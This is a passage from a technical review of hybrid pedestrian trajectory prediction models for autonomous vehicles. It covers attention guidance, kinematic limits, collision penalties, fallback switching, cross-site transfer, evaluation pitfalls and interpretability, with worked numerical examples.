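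Here V is the strength of the neighbour's field at the predicted road user's position. Baden (2024), in *Prior Knowledge Integration for Feasible and Interpretable Trajectory Prediction*, the thesis behind TPK, gives the weights:

importance = 0.15 · presence + 0.85 · approach

For a stationary neighbour, the program multiplies the result by 0.25, because parked cars and waiting pedestrians usually matter less. It then converts the results for all neighbours into positive shares that add up to 1. Baden chose the weights by intuition, since calibrating them systematically would have taken too much computing.

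The score should be high for a car coming up fast from far behind and low for a parked car that the road user has already passed. The printed formula does not always achieve this, because it shifts a moving neighbour's field forwards by the distance to the predicted road user, so V reaches its maximum of 1 for anybody straight ahead, at any distance.

Suppose a car 20 m away is moving at 10 m/s towards a pedestrian standing in its path. V is 1 both now and a second later, when the car is 10 m away, so the approach part is zero. The presence part is exp(−20/20) ≈ 0.37, which gives an importance of 0.055. A parked car 5 m away has a presence of exp(−5/20) ≈ 0.78 and an importance of 0.15 · 0.78 · 0.25 ≈ 0.029. The approaching car ranks higher only because the formula multiplies the importance of stationary neighbours by 0.25. Unless the program differs from the printed formula, the score largely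 fails to reflect the danger of a head-on approach.

### Multiplying or gating

Baden and colleagues tried two ways of combining the importance β with the network's own attention score α. Multiply-and-renormalise multiplies the two for each neighbour and divides by the total:

combined_j = α_j · β_j / (sum of α_k · β_k over all neighbours k)

Gating-and-loss takes a weighted average. A small extra network sets a gate σ between 0 and 1 for each neighbour, and the program rescales the results to add up to 1:

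combined_j = σ_j · α_j + (1 − σ_j) · β_j

Suppose a pedestrian has two neighbours, an approaching car and a parked car. The network mostly attends to the parked car, and the rule favours the approaching one. With illustrative numbers:

| | Approaching car | Parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own attention | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Rule-based importance | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Multiply and renormalise | 0.69 | 0.31 |
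| Gate of 0.5 for both | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Gate of 1 for both | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In the multiplied version, the products are 0.18 and 0.08, and dividing each by their sum, 0.26, gives shares of 0.69 and 0.31. The network can still learn to undo this adjustment. If training favours the original shares of 0.20 and 0.80, the network can learn to output 0.027 and 0.973, which return to 0.20 and 0.80 after multiplying by the rule's scores and rescaling. It can't do this for a neighbour with an importance of exactly zero, but the formula that produces the shares never gives zero.

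A gate of 1 removes the rule's influence. To discourage this, Baden and colleagues added the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rule's scores and the combined scores to the training loss. In the example, this divergence is 1.15 with a gate of 1 and 0.29 with a gate of 0.5. When the new term had the same weight as the others, training reduced it almost to zero at the expense of the forecast, so they cut its weight to a tenth.

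Even perfectly guided attention would not control the forecast, because HPTR's decoder has more attention layers after the guided one. These layers use information from all the road users again, and no rule guides them.

### Are forecasts worse when the network departs from the rule?

On Argoverse 2, Baden and colleagues measured how far each forecast's attention scores were from the rule's scores, and correlated that gap with the error of the best of six predicted paths. Without steering, the correlation was 0.13, so the network's errors tended to be slightly larger when its attention was further from the rule. With the gate and the extra loss, the correlation rose to 0.23. A cruder rule based only on distance gave −0.13.

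Baden and colleagues suggest that a large departure could serve as a warning, for example to call in a safety driver. But even a correlation of 0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in error. In the complete TPK system the correlation was 0.12, no higher than without steering, so an alarm based on the departure would miss many bad forecasts and go off for many good ones. They used either the network's own scores or the combined ones to calculate the departure, choosing whichever gave the stronger correlation, which favours a positive result. And since 92% of the predicted road users were vehicles, the correlation is weak evidence about pedestrians.

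Steering had little effect on accuracy. The average error over all road users stayed at 0.82 m, while the error for pedestrians rose from 0.44 to 0.47 m. The rule probably did not cause that increase, because in Baden's tests the new class-specific attention layers raised the pedestrian error to 0.49 m without any rule.

### Limiting what the network can output

A kinematic layer gives firmer control. The network no longer outputs positions. It outputs accelerations or similar quantities, and fixed equations turn these into a path. To keep an acceleration within bounds, TPK passes the network's raw output u through the function tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1:

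acceleration = 8 · tanh(u) m/s²

A raw output of 0.5 becomes 3.7 m/s², and a raw output of 10 becomes almost exactly 8 m/s². The network cannot exceed the 8 m/s² limit, whatever its weights.

Cars have well-established equations of motion, but researchers have not agreed on any for pedestrians. Baden and colleagues compared three:

- In a single integrator, the network chooses a new velocity at every step.
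- In a double integrator, it chooses an acceleration in any direction, and the pedestrian keeps their velocity from the previous step.
- In a unicycle, it chooses an acceleration along the current heading and a rate of turning.

The double integrator updates the position and velocity like this:

new position = position + velocity · Δt + ½ · acceleration · Δt²

new velocity = velocity + acceleration · Δt

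If a pedestrian is walking at 1.4 m/s and can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² forwards or backwards, the double integrator moves them between 0.10 and 0.18 m in a 0.1 s step. The single integrator limits only speed, to 10 m/s, so a pedestrian could land anywhere within a metre, even if they were standing still a moment earlier. The unicycle is too restrictive, because it can't represent a sidestep or a quick turn on the spot, and people do both.

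Baden and colleagues measured how much each motion model restricts real walking by having it follow recorded pedestrian paths as closely as it could. The single integrator reproduced the paths exactly, the double integrator had an average error of 0.0002 m, and the unicycle was off by 0.52 m, which is more than the total forecasting error of their finished pedestrian predictor. They chose the double integrator because it limits acceleration while adding almost no error.

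The limits are loose. Baden derived them partly from Usain Bolt's world-record 100-metre sprint, in which he reached about 9.5 m/s² and 12 m/s. TPK limits acceleration to 8 m/s² and speed to 10 m/s, which would still let a pedestrian standing at the kerb cross the 3 m width of a car's driving corridor in 0.87 seconds. The layer would accept a forecast of such a crossing, although hardly any pedestrian moves like that.

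### What the limits cost

In HPTR's forecasts, 17% of the steps exceeded a limit on acceleration or curvature, and 88% of the paths did so at least once. Adding the kinematic layer reduced both figures to zero. In the recordings, 9.3% of steps also exceeded a limit, with accelerations of up to 202 m/s² for vehicles and 31 m/s² for pedestrians. These are tracking errors, which an unrestricted network can learn to reproduce.

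The following errors are for the best of six paths, after 15 passes through the training data:

| Version | All road users, ADE / FDE (m) | Pedestrians, ADE / FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|
| HPTR | 0.82 / 1.49 | 0.44 / 0.80 |
| With guided attention | 0.82 / 1.46 | 0.47 / 0.84 |
| With kinematic layers | 1.05 / 1.80 | 0.49 / 0.88 |
| With both, and class-specific attention | 0.97 / 1.67 | 0.47 / 0.85 |

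For pedestrians, the complete system's average error is only 3 cm higher than HPTR's, but over all road users it is 18% higher. Baden and colleagues call the drop in accuracy slight, but their final comparison is between a TPK trained for 30 passes, which has an error of 0.90 m, and an HPTR trained for 15. The original HPTR, trained for 75 passes with a different loss function, reached 0.69 m.

They attribute the loss largely to impossible movements in the recordings, which a restricted model can't copy. That is plausible for vehicles but can't explain the pedestrian result, because the double integrator can follow the recorded pedestrians almost perfectly, yet adding the kinematic layers still raised the pedestrian error by 5 cm. Perhaps accelerations are harder to learn than positions, since an error in an early acceleration shifts every later position.

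Kinematic layers can improve accuracy. *Hybrid Machine Learning Model with a Constrained Action Space for Trajectory Prediction* (Fertig, Balasubramanian and Botsch, 2025) reports an ADE of 2.2 m without equations of motion and between 1.60 and 1.73 m with them, for vehicles in the first Argoverse dataset. But the layer in this study had no built-in limits, and the largest acceleration it received in each scene ranged from −34 to 138 m/s². A kinematic layer therefore guarantees physically possible movement only if something also bounds its inputs.

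### Penalising broken rules during training

Fertig and colleagues penalized these accelerations by adding 1 to the training loss for every step outside the permitted range. The largest acceleration per scene then ranged from −1.23 to 5.37 m/s². This is a large improvement, but the penalty as printed in the paper jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no useful derivative for training. Either the program used a smoother version, or the improvement had another cause.

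For pedestrians, designers mostly penalise collisions:

training loss = forecast error + λ · collision penalty

The weight λ sets how much a collision counts relative to an inaccurate position. For Social LSTM, Dang (2025), in *Simulation and prediction of dense crowd dynamics*, took the penalty from an expert model based on time-to-collision τ:

penalty = tanh(E), with E = 1.5 · exp(−τ/3) / τ²

Suppose two people, each with a radius of 0.2 m, stand 4 m apart and walk towards each other at 1 m/s. The gap between their bodies is 3.6 m and closes at 2 m/s, so τ is 1.8 s, E is 0.25 and the penalty is also about 0.25. Half a second before contact, E is 5.1 and the penalty is almost exactly 1.

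The tanh prevents enormous penalties but flattens the penalty curve where a collision is most imminent. Delaying a collision from 1.8 to 1.9 s lowers the penalty by 0.03, while delaying one from 0.5 to 0.6 s lowers it by only 0.002. The penalty therefore gives training a much weaker signal to correct the most dangerous encounters.

Dang trained the network 12 times for each value of λ. On ETH/UCY, a λ of 2 reduced the share of scenes with a predicted collision from 19.9% to 11.7%, and the average error rose only from 0.56 to 0.57 m. In denser crowds, filmed at the 2022 Festival of Lights in Lyon, a λ of 0.5 reduced that share from 30.6% to 24.7%. But a λ of 2 raised it to 45.8%, and the error rose from 0.42 to 0.53 m. Dang suggests that the collision penalties from so many neighbours added up and overwhelmed the rest of the training.

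*Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* uses the space that bodies occupy. For every pair of predicted positions at a distance d below 2R, the program adds

penalty = 1 − d/(2R)

The program estimates R, a person's radius, by taking the recorded pairs of people who came within 0.4 m of each other and halving their average distance. R is therefore smaller when a crowd is tightly packed. With an R of 0.163 m, two people 0.2 m apart incur a penalty of 0.39, and two people 0.35 m apart incur none. With a fixed radius of 0.2 m, the penalties would be 0.50 and 0.13, and the network would learn to avoid distances that are normal in a dense crowd.

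The researchers trained Social LSTM on tracks from the same festival with three different losses. The table gives the share of predicted paths with a collision, followed by the ADE:

| Crowd density | Distance error only | With a time-to-collision penalty | With the occupied-space penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40.6%, 0.50 m | 37.5%, 0.47 m | 22.9%, 0.46 m |
| Medium | 29.2%, 0.35 m | 20.6%, 0.31 m | 12.3%, 0.32 m |
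| High | 33.8%, 0.24 m | 19.3%, 0.25 m | 25.5%, 0.24 m |
| Very high | 51.3%, 0.26 m | 38.7%, 0.32 m | 47.4%, 0.24 m |

The occupied-space penalty reduced collisions at every density without making the positions less accurate. In the two densest groups, the time-to-collision penalty prevented more collisions but produced larger errors. The low-density result comes from only 96 test paths, where the number with a collision fell from 39 to 22.

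Many collisions remain in every case. The test counts a collision whenever two people's centres come within 0.4 m, which does happen in a packed square, so some of these are not really mistakes. But crowding can't explain the 22.9% at low density. The penalty applies only during training, and nothing checks the network's forecasts for collisions afterwards.

### Penalties from the physics of flow

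A penalty can also concern the crowd as a whole. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *STDDN*, trained a crowd simulator with the continuity equation, which physicists use for fluids:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇ · (ρv) = 0

Here ρ is the density of people and v is their velocity. The equation means that people do not appear or vanish, so the number in any area changes only when somebody walks in or out. If a square of pavement holds five people, and two enter while one leaves, it then holds six.

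STDDN's network predicts each person's next acceleration. During training, a second part of the system lays a grid over the scene, calculates how the predicted movements would change the density in each cell, and compares the result with the recording:

loss = λ₁ · (error in velocity) + λ₂ · (error in density)

A person who crosses from one cell to the next would normally change both cells' counts abruptly, so training could not use the derivative. Liu and colleagues therefore spread each person over nearby cells, with the largest share in the closest one.

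STDDN was tested in crowd simulations lasting several minutes, with everyone's destination given. On the GC dataset, a 300-second recording of a dense crowd, it had a mean error of 0.89, compared with 0.91 for the best earlier hybrid and 1.26 for the social force model. Without its density part, STDDN's error rose to 1.38, worse than the social force model's. On UCY, removing the density part raised the error from 1.77 to 2.49. These results are good evidence that the physics helps in long simulations, where small errors accumulate. They have much less time to accumulate in a car's forecast of a few seconds.

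STDDN's program also applies the physical law more loosely than the written equation does. It adds learned weights and offsets, and it calculates the inflow and outflow from different time steps, so the two need not balance exactly. After training, the program drops the density part and runs only the network. Even an exact continuity equation would allow two people to stand in the same spot, because it tracks only the number of people in each cell, not the space between them.

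### Overruling the network

A designer can let the network make its forecast without interference, then discard the forecast if it fails a check. *An Agent-Based Model for Trajectory Modelling in Shared Spaces* (Johora, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) does this with the network LSTM-DBSCAN and GSFM, the expert model that combines social forces with a game. Both models predict everyone's paths from the same observations. If the time-to-collision between any two road users on the network's paths is below one second, the program uses GSFM's paths. Otherwise, it keeps the network's.

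Johora and colleagues tested the combination on the same 89 shared-space scenes they had used to compare the two models separately. It made smaller errors than GSFM on both datasets, HBS and DUT. It was less accurate than the network at first, but more accurate after 12.5 seconds on HBS (25 steps) and 6.5 seconds on DUT (13 steps). They conclude that the combination outperforms both models, but the network alone was more accurate over the 3 to 5 seconds that matter most for a car.

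Switching to the fallback improves overall accuracy if the fallback is more accurate than the network in the scenes where it takes over, even if it is less accurate across all scenes. Suppose the check fails in 20 of 100 scenes, and the network's average error in those 20 is 1.0 m. If GSFM's average error there is 0.7 m, switching lowers the average error over all 100 scenes by 6 cm. If it is 1.2 m, switching raises the overall average by 4 cm, and the car gets less accurate predictions in exchange for paths that look safer. Johora and colleagues do not report the errors for the overruled scenes separately. Baden and colleagues say that the fallback in SafetyNet, a driving system that replaces physically impossible paths with rule-based ones, reduces accuracy.

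A more serious problem is that a predicted conflict may be correct. Suppose the network correctly predicts that a pedestrian looking at a phone will step out in front of the car. The forecast fails the check because it contains a near-collision, and GSFM replaces it with one in which somebody gives way. A planner relying on that forecast may not brake. Removing collisions makes sense when simulating ordinary traffic, because they are rare. But a car has to anticipate them, so a failed check should probably make it more cautious, not just replace the forecast with one that has no conflict. Collision penalties in training carry a milder form of the same risk.

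### What happens at the handover?

A fixed threshold can make forecasts unstable. A car updates its forecast several times a second, and over three updates the time-to-collision might be 1.05, 0.95 and 1.02 seconds. If the network predicts that a pedestrian will be 1 m into the road and GSFM predicts that they will wait 0.5 m short of it, the predicted position jumps by 1.5 m and back, although the pedestrian's movement has hardly changed. The planner might brake, release the brake and brake again. A designer could have the system return to the network only when the time-to-collision exceeds the threshold by some margin, but Johora and colleagues describe no such rule.

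The program also has to decide whose paths to replace. If it replaces only those of the two road users in conflict, a third person keeps a path that the network predicted with those two moving differently. A pedestrian who now waits at the kerb, for example, may be standing in someone else's predicted path. Replacing everyone's path avoids this but discards good forecasts for people who were not involved in the conflict. Either way, the program would have to check the new paths for conflicts, but the published procedure checks only the network's original paths.

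Assigning a model to each zone avoids rapid switching, because pedestrians change models only when they walk into another zone. Dang used this method to simulate crowds leaving the Lyon festival, choosing one of two expert models for each zone according to its expected density, and proposes doing the same with separately trained networks. However, a zone keeps its model even if its actual density turns out quite different.

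### Which methods give a guarantee?

| Method | What holds for every forecast | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Steering attention | Nothing about the path | The network works around the rule |
| Kinematic layer with limits | Acceleration and speed stay within the limits | The path is possible but wrong, or two paths collide |
| Penalty in training | Nothing | The network breaks the rule in a new scene |
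| Overruling | The program never uses a network path that fails the check | The replacement is worse or causes another conflict |

Only the kinematic layer and the switch give guarantees, because they act on the network's output for every forecast. An engineer can verify these guarantees by reading a few lines of code, without understanding the network. With steering and penalties, the engineer has to test the trained network on many scenes and can only estimate how often it will break the rule.

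Each guarantee covers only the property its designers specified, so all four methods can miss the mistake that is most dangerous for the pedestrian. Suppose a pedestrian is about to cross, but the network predicts that they will keep walking along the pavement. The network's attention may be on the approaching car, as the rule recommends. The predicted path is physically possible and collides with nobody, so the kinematic layer does not change it, a collision penalty would be zero, and the switch keeps it.

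## Do these models hold up around vehicles and in new places?

Most of the accuracy scores for hybrid models come from the ETH/UCY datasets, in which pedestrians don't interact with moving cars. Golchoubian and colleagues consider pedestrian-only models hardly usable in a self-driving car, because these models leave out how the vehicle's movement affects people's decisions. Encounters with cars also follow different patterns from encounters between pedestrians, since cars are larger and faster than people and can't move sideways.

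Pedestrians react differently to a car depending on the direction it comes from. *Agent-Based Modeling for Predicting Pedestrian Trajectories Around an Autonomous Vehicle* (Prédhumeau, Mancheva et al., 2022) draws on videos and earlier studies of people and vehicles in shared spaces. When a car came from the front or from behind, people moved out of its way and walked past it. When their path crossed the car's, they mostly kept their line and changed their speed. Some ran, some slowed down or stopped, and some hesitated and stepped back. A social force model with one set of parameters has trouble reproducing both patterns. In the paper's simulations, the model's pedestrians swerved as they crossed in front of a car, while real pedestrians walked straight.

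The vehicle's behaviour also changes what pedestrians do. In *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, Li, Feng and Krueger (2026) had 51 people walk across a virtual shopping street while an automated shuttle approached at 15 km/h. People crossed in front of the shuttle in 261 of 266 trials (98%) when it gave way, but in 82 of 271 (30%) when it kept its speed. A forecast that is right for one of these shuttle behaviours will therefore often be wrong for the other.

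A recording contains only one version of each encounter, so it can't show what a pedestrian would have done if the car had braked later. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open-loop operation, where a model produces a fixed path from one observation, from closed-loop operation, where it reacts to new observations at every step. The standard trajectory benchmarks are open-loop. Simulators don't necessarily solve the problem, because many replay recorded pedestrian paths regardless of what the car does.

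Near-misses are also rare in the data. Prédhumeau and colleagues saw no collisions in their calibration recordings and found no usable collision statistics for such low speeds, where accidents are seldom serious enough to report. This shortage favors expert models, since a person can write a rule for jumping back from a car without any examples of it, but it also makes it hard to check whether the rule is right.

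### From a car park in Ohio to one in Nantes

Prédhumeau and colleagues built an expert model for encounters of this kind. It uses social forces while a pedestrian and the car are not in conflict. When they are, a decision model takes over and chooses among the observed behaviours, such as running or stopping. They calibrated it on CITR, a set of drone recordings from a car park at Ohio State University, where eight people at a time met a golf cart in 16 staged encounters.

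They tried 486 combinations of five parameters on three selections from 12 of these encounters. The best threshold for treating a collision as imminent was 3 seconds for one selection, 2 for another and 1 for the third. The threshold was therefore poorly determined even within one car park, which is a weak basis for using it in another. They chose the combination with the 2-second threshold, which had the lowest error on its test encounters.

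On the four held-out encounters, the model predicted pedestrians' positions after five seconds no more accurately than a plain social force model. It was better at predicting how close people would come to the car, except when the car came from behind. It also produced one collision in 640 simulated walks (0.16%), compared with 14 (2.19%) for the social force model, but those walks repeat the starting positions of 32 pedestrians.

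They then ran the model without recalibration on 19 staged encounters in a car park in Nantes, recorded by sensors on the car itself:

| Average error | CITR (Ohio) | Nantes |
|---|---|---|
| Position over five seconds (ADE) | 0.89 m | 1.21 m |
| Walking speed | 0.43 m/s | 0.48 m/s |
| Walking direction | 12° | 31° |
| Closest distance to the car | 0.71 m | 1.93 m |

Prédhumeau and colleagues conclude that the model generalises well. The position error grew by about a third, which is perhaps tolerable, but the error in the closest distance almost tripled, and that distance matters a great deal in driving. They suggest that people in France may keep a different distance from cars than people in the United States do, or that a full-sized Renault may affect pedestrians differently from a golf cart. The larger errors also reflect worse measurements, because the sensors missed some pedestrians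 and the data left out parked cars that restricted where people could walk.

Some of the inputs were better than a real car would have. The program gave each simulated pedestrian a destination from the recording and moved the simulated car along its true path. But it drew each person's preferred speed at random, even though a real car could measure it.

The Nantes test included no other model for comparison, not even constant velocity. Prédhumeau and colleagues argue that networks trained on a few scenes don't carry over to new ones, but a network might have lost more or less accuracy in Nantes than their model did. The test shows that an expert model can run in a new place with moderate errors, but not that expert knowledge made this possible.

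### Three shared spaces, three calibrations

Johora, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Generalizability of Motion Models for Road Users*, applied the game-theoretic social force model (GSFM) to three shared spaces: HBS in Hamburg, DUT in Dalian and CITR in Ohio. They recalibrated the model for each place and added new behaviours by hand, enabling each one only where they had observed it. For example, pedestrians step aside for a car in front of or behind them only in CITR, and cars swerve around pedestrians only in DUT.

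The table compares a plain social force model with the version of GSFM that has one set of parameters for all pedestrians at a site. Both models are recalibrated for each site, and the errors are adjusted for path length.

| Site | Encounters | GSFM, ADE / FDE (m) | Social force model, ADE / FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBS | 103 | 0.75 / 0.83 | 1.12 / 1.16 |
| DUT | 30 | 0.71 / 1.22 | 1.50 / 2.26 |
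| CITR | 26 | 0.58 / 0.88 | 1.19 / 1.79 |

GSFM was clearly more accurate at all three sites. Its simulated pedestrians also overlapped with cars less often in HBS and CITR, though only slightly less in the crowded DUT scenes. However, the destination and desired speed came from the pedestrian's full recorded path, including the part the model was supposed to reproduce. Johora and colleagues also don't describe a separate set of test encounters, so they probably measured the errors on the same encounters they used for calibration.

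The calibrated parameters suggest that the model would have done poorly without recalibration. In GSFM, a car's repulsion on a pedestrian has a strength of 11.7 and a range of 0.91 m in Hamburg, 4.5 and 0.27 m in Dalian, and 1.5 and 0.69 m in Ohio. At a gap of 1 m, the formula A · exp(−gap/B) gives

Hamburg: 11.7 · exp(−1/0.91) ≈ 3.9

Dalian: 4.5 · exp(−1/0.27) ≈ 0.11

Ohio: 1.5 · exp(−1/0.69) ≈ 0.35

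A car 1 m away therefore repels a simulated pedestrian about 35 times as strongly in Hamburg as in Dalian. People in the DUT recordings do keep smaller distances, but the difference is hardly that large. The forces may partly make up for differences elsewhere in the model, such as in the game that decides who goes first.

Johora and Müller (2022) tested transferability more directly in *On Intercultural Transferability and Calibration of Heterogeneous Shared Space Motion Models*. They define it as a model's ability to reproduce realistic behaviour in a different setting with little or no modification. They built GSFM on the Hamburg data and applied it to the Chinese shared space, where it did not reproduce well how people and cars moved. Its performance became satisfactory after they analysed the new place and added its social norms to the model.

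So the expert rules did not transfer without revision. Their advantage was that researchers could see which rule didn't fit and write another. This helps a team preparing a car for a new city, but only if someone has first recorded and studied the traffic there.

### Automated shuttles and eye gaze

Li and colleagues used their virtual street to test whether a network predicts movement better when it is given data on where people are looking. The shuttle approached at an angle of 45°, 90° or 135°, and sometimes a second shuttle followed 3 or 5 seconds behind. They had 537 trials after removing faulty ones. The network received two seconds of movement and predicted the next two.

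| Input to the network | FDE, one forecast (cm) | FDE, best of 20 (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Movement and distance to the shuttles | 23.9 | 11.2 |
| Plus gaze direction | 23.0 | 10.7 |
| Plus facts about the situation | 22.7 | 10.3 |
| Plus both | 21.9 | 9.9 |

The facts about the situation were the angle, whether the shuttle would give way, whether it displayed a signal saying so, and whether a second shuttle was coming. Together with gaze, they reduced the final error by 8.5%, or 2 cm. Without gaze, they helped only in the longer forecasts and made the network slightly worse in forecasts below one second.

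One of these facts, whether the shuttle will give way, isn't visible to the pedestrian until the shuttle starts to brake 12 m away. A self-driving vehicle can fairly use this information about itself because it has access to its own plan, but it doesn't have the same information about other vehicles.

Li and colleagues' network contains no expert model, and human knowledge entered only through the choice of inputs, so we can't use it to judge whether an expert model improves transfer. The researchers kept each participant's data within a single set (training, validation or test), so the network had to make predictions for people who weren't in its training data. But everyone walked in the same virtual street, and most participants were students. No public dataset combines precise eye tracking with real encounters of this kind, so they couldn't test the network on a real street.

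Without information about gaze or the situation, the model's final error was 21.3 cm when the shuttle approached at 90° and 27.2 cm when it approached at 45°. Simulator studies have mostly used perpendicular crossings, so a model may be less accurate in an open square than it was in those studies.

### Time-to-collision at one intersection

Of these tests, only the one by Avineri and colleagues combined a hand-written formula with a neural network in traffic. They calculated the time-to-collision between each pedestrian and up to nine vehicles, and marked four zones by hand: a zebra crossing and three places where people often cross informally. An LSTM used the collision times, the zones and the pedestrian's positions over the previous 1.6 seconds to predict the next 2.4 seconds.

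All the data came from one of the four intersections in inD. The table shows the number of large errors among 59,095 test forecasts. "Weighted" means training put extra weight on large errors.

| Network | ADE / FDE (m) | ADE above 1 m | FDE above 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions only | 0.210 / 0.550 | 247 | 7,521 |
| All inputs, fed in directly | 1.562 / 3.732 | 32,431 | 52,718 |
| All inputs, compressed first | 0.205 / 0.545 | 213 | 7,271 |
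| Positions only, weighted | 0.190 / 0.503 | 161 | 6,033 |
| All inputs, compressed first, weighted | 0.184 / 0.491 | 107 | 5,655 |

Feeding the new inputs straight into the LSTM made it more than seven times less accurate. The program set the collision time to 0 for absent vehicles and to a very large number for vehicles not on a collision course, so an absent vehicle looked almost the same as one about to hit the pedestrian. This may be one reason for the loss of accuracy. Compressing the history of collision times into two numbers, and the history of zones into another two, avoided the problem.

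With the weighted training, the extra inputs reduced the average error by only 6 mm, but they reduced the number of forecasts with an ADE above 1 m by a third. Avineri and colleagues did not test the collision times and the zones separately, so either could be responsible. The networks with and without the extra inputs also differed in size, which could explain some of the gain.

They did not test transfer, although inD has three more intersections. Time-to-collision could probably be used at another site, since the formula is the same everywhere. The zones could not be reused as they stand, because the network has learned what people do in specific parts of one intersection in Aachen, such as its second informal crossing area. For a different junction, somebody would have to draw new zones and train the network again.

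### What the usual scores hide

Average error barely reflects dangerous cases because they are a small part of the data. If one forecast in 100 concerns a pedestrian about to step in front of a car, increasing a model's error in those cases from 0.5 to 1.5 m raises its average error by only 1 cm. Avineri and colleagues' best network has an average final error of 0.49 m, but 9.6% of its forecasts end more than 1 m from the true position.

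Counting large errors is better, but it still doesn't distinguish a one-metre error along the pavement from a one-metre error into the road. Avineri and colleagues chose their 1 m threshold themselves and do not present it as a boundary between safe and unsafe.

Prédhumeau and colleagues point out that displacement error can even favour a forecast that contains a collision. Suppose a pedestrian stops at the edge of the car's path. One model predicts that they will walk 1.5 m further and be hit, and another that they will run 5 m and get across safely. The first model scores better because its error is smaller, although running across was realistic and being hit was not. Prédhumeau and colleagues therefore also compared the closest distance to the car and the number of collisions.

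Scoring only the best of several predicted paths favours models that spread out their predictions. Suppose a pedestrian could end up anywhere along a 4 m line from the pavement to the middle of the road. If a model spaces 20 predicted endpoints evenly along the line, 20 cm apart, one is always within 10 cm of the pedestrian's actual endpoint. This model scores better than one that places all 20 predictions half a metre from the actual endpoint, even though it gives no indication of whether the person will cross.

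The shuttle study shows how much the scoring method can change the reported error. Li and colleagues' basic network outputs one bell-shaped distribution for each future step. Its final error is 23.9 cm when they score its most likely path, and 11.2 cm when they draw 20 samples from the same distributions and keep the best. The change in scoring lowered the error by 12.7 cm with the same network and inputs, while adding gaze and facts about the situation lowered it by a total of 2.0 cm.

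### Near-identical frames in training and test data

Researchers usually cut each recorded track into many overlapping samples. In the time-to-collision study, each sample has 20 positions and starts 0.2 seconds after the previous one, so consecutive samples share 19 positions. If researchers randomly assigned 80% of such samples to training and the rest to testing, a typical test sample would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of its two direct neighbours in the training data. A network could then score well by memorising the track.

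Avineri and colleagues avoided this by assigning whole tracks to either the training or the test data. But two people who cross together follow nearly the same path at the same time, in front of the same cars, and one of their tracks can be in the training data while the other is in the test data. The test tracks also come from the same intersection as the training tracks, with the same kerbs and local habits. The test therefore measures how well the network predicts other pedestrians at the intersection that supplied its training data.

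Overlap also makes a test look larger than it is. The 59,095 test forecasts come from at most about 420 pedestrians, or roughly 140 forecasts per person. The extra inputs removed 54 of the forecasts with a large ADE. One person can easily account for a dozen of these in a row, so the whole improvement might come from a handful of people. Avineri and colleagues also had no third set of data for choosing between network designs and used the test results instead, which tends to make the final figures slightly too good.

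### What would a fair test hold constant?

None of these studies compares a hybrid with an ordinary network at a site new to both. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* states that hybrids are more robust, particularly in shared spaces, but does not test this. Cheng and colleagues compared an expert model with a network on HBS and DUT, but fitted the models with recordings from both places. Neural Social Physics had few collisions in crowds denser than those in its training data, but this did not test it on a new street with cars.

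A fair test would train the models at some sites and score them at another, with at least four models: the hybrid, the same network without its expert part, the expert model alone, and constant velocity. With illustrative average errors, the result might look like this:

| Model | Known sites (m) | New site (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Expert model | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Network | 0.40 | 0.70 |
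| Hybrid | 0.42 | 0.55 |

Here the expert part would increase the error by 2 cm at the known sites and reduce it by 15 cm at the new one. The table includes constant velocity because that model has nothing to calibrate, so the small increase in its error shows that the new site is only slightly harder. Prédhumeau and colleagues report results for only the second row of such a table.

All the models would need the same information. If the expert model receives each pedestrian's destination, the network has to receive it too, or the test measures the value of knowing the destination. The same applies to data from the new site. Johora and colleagues recalibrated GSFM on 30 encounters in Dalian, so a network compared with GSFM should be trained on the same 30.

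The hybrid and the network without the expert part must also be trained the same way. Schöller and colleagues cut a simple network's error in an unseen scene by about four fifths through better preparation of its training data alone. If only the hybrid had been trained on the better data, the improvement would have been wrongly attributed to the expert part. For the same reason, the two models should have about the same number of adjustable weights, and each should be trained several times, since results vary between runs.

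The scoring would use the same number of predicted paths and the same forecast length for every model, with results for encounters with vehicles reported separately. Each pedestrian or encounter would count once, even if the recording provides many overlapping samples of it.

An experiment like the shuttle study can test what happens when a self-driving car drives differently from the people in the data, because the researchers decide when the shuttle gives way. Recordings alone can't test this. Researchers could train a hybrid and an ordinary network on only the trials in which the shuttle kept going, then test both on trials in which it stopped. If the expert part captures something general about how people react to vehicles, the hybrid should lose less accuracy than the network.

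## How much of a hybrid model can people understand, and does it help safety assessment?

The usual argument that hybrids are transparent has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People can understand the expert part.
2. The expert part shapes the forecast.
3. Therefore, people can understand the forecast.

The first premise mostly holds, since a person can read a repulsion formula or a payoff table, although this gets harder as the rules multiply. The second premise depends on what a particular network learned, and developers seldom test it. Baden criticises earlier work on hybrids based on the social force model for not evaluating how the forces improved forecasts, partly because the forces entered the network in a way that hid their influence. Even in TPK, which Baden and colleagues designed to expose that influence, forecast errors were only weakly linked to departures from the model's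 rule.

Baden calls a forecast interpretable if a human "can understand the cause of the decision" to predict one path rather than another. Neural Social Physics does not meet this definition for a pedestrian at the kerb, because its forces show how the pedestrian would cross the road but not why the destination network predicted that they would cross.

When a hybrid model feeds the expert model's output into a network, the step engineers can't follow comes after the expert model instead of before it. They can read the repulsion the expert model calculates for an approaching car, but they can't follow what the network does with it. In both designs, the explanation covers only the calculation outside the network.

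The argument therefore also requires that either the network contributes little or people can check what it contributes. A predicted destination is fairly easy to check, because the recording shows where the pedestrian went. Nobody can measure the strength of a social force, so a network's prediction of it is much harder to check, even though "repulsion strength" sounds just as clear as "destination".

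### Reasonable explanations and true ones

*Toward Explainability in Urban Motion Prediction* (Okanovic, Stolz and Hillbrand, 2024) quotes the ISO 22989 definition of explainability as a system's ability to express the important "factors influencing a decision" in a way that humans can understand. An explanation can fail this definition by naming the wrong factors or by being hard to understand. Researchers call an explanation faithful if the factors it names influenced the output, and plausible if it looks reasonable to people.

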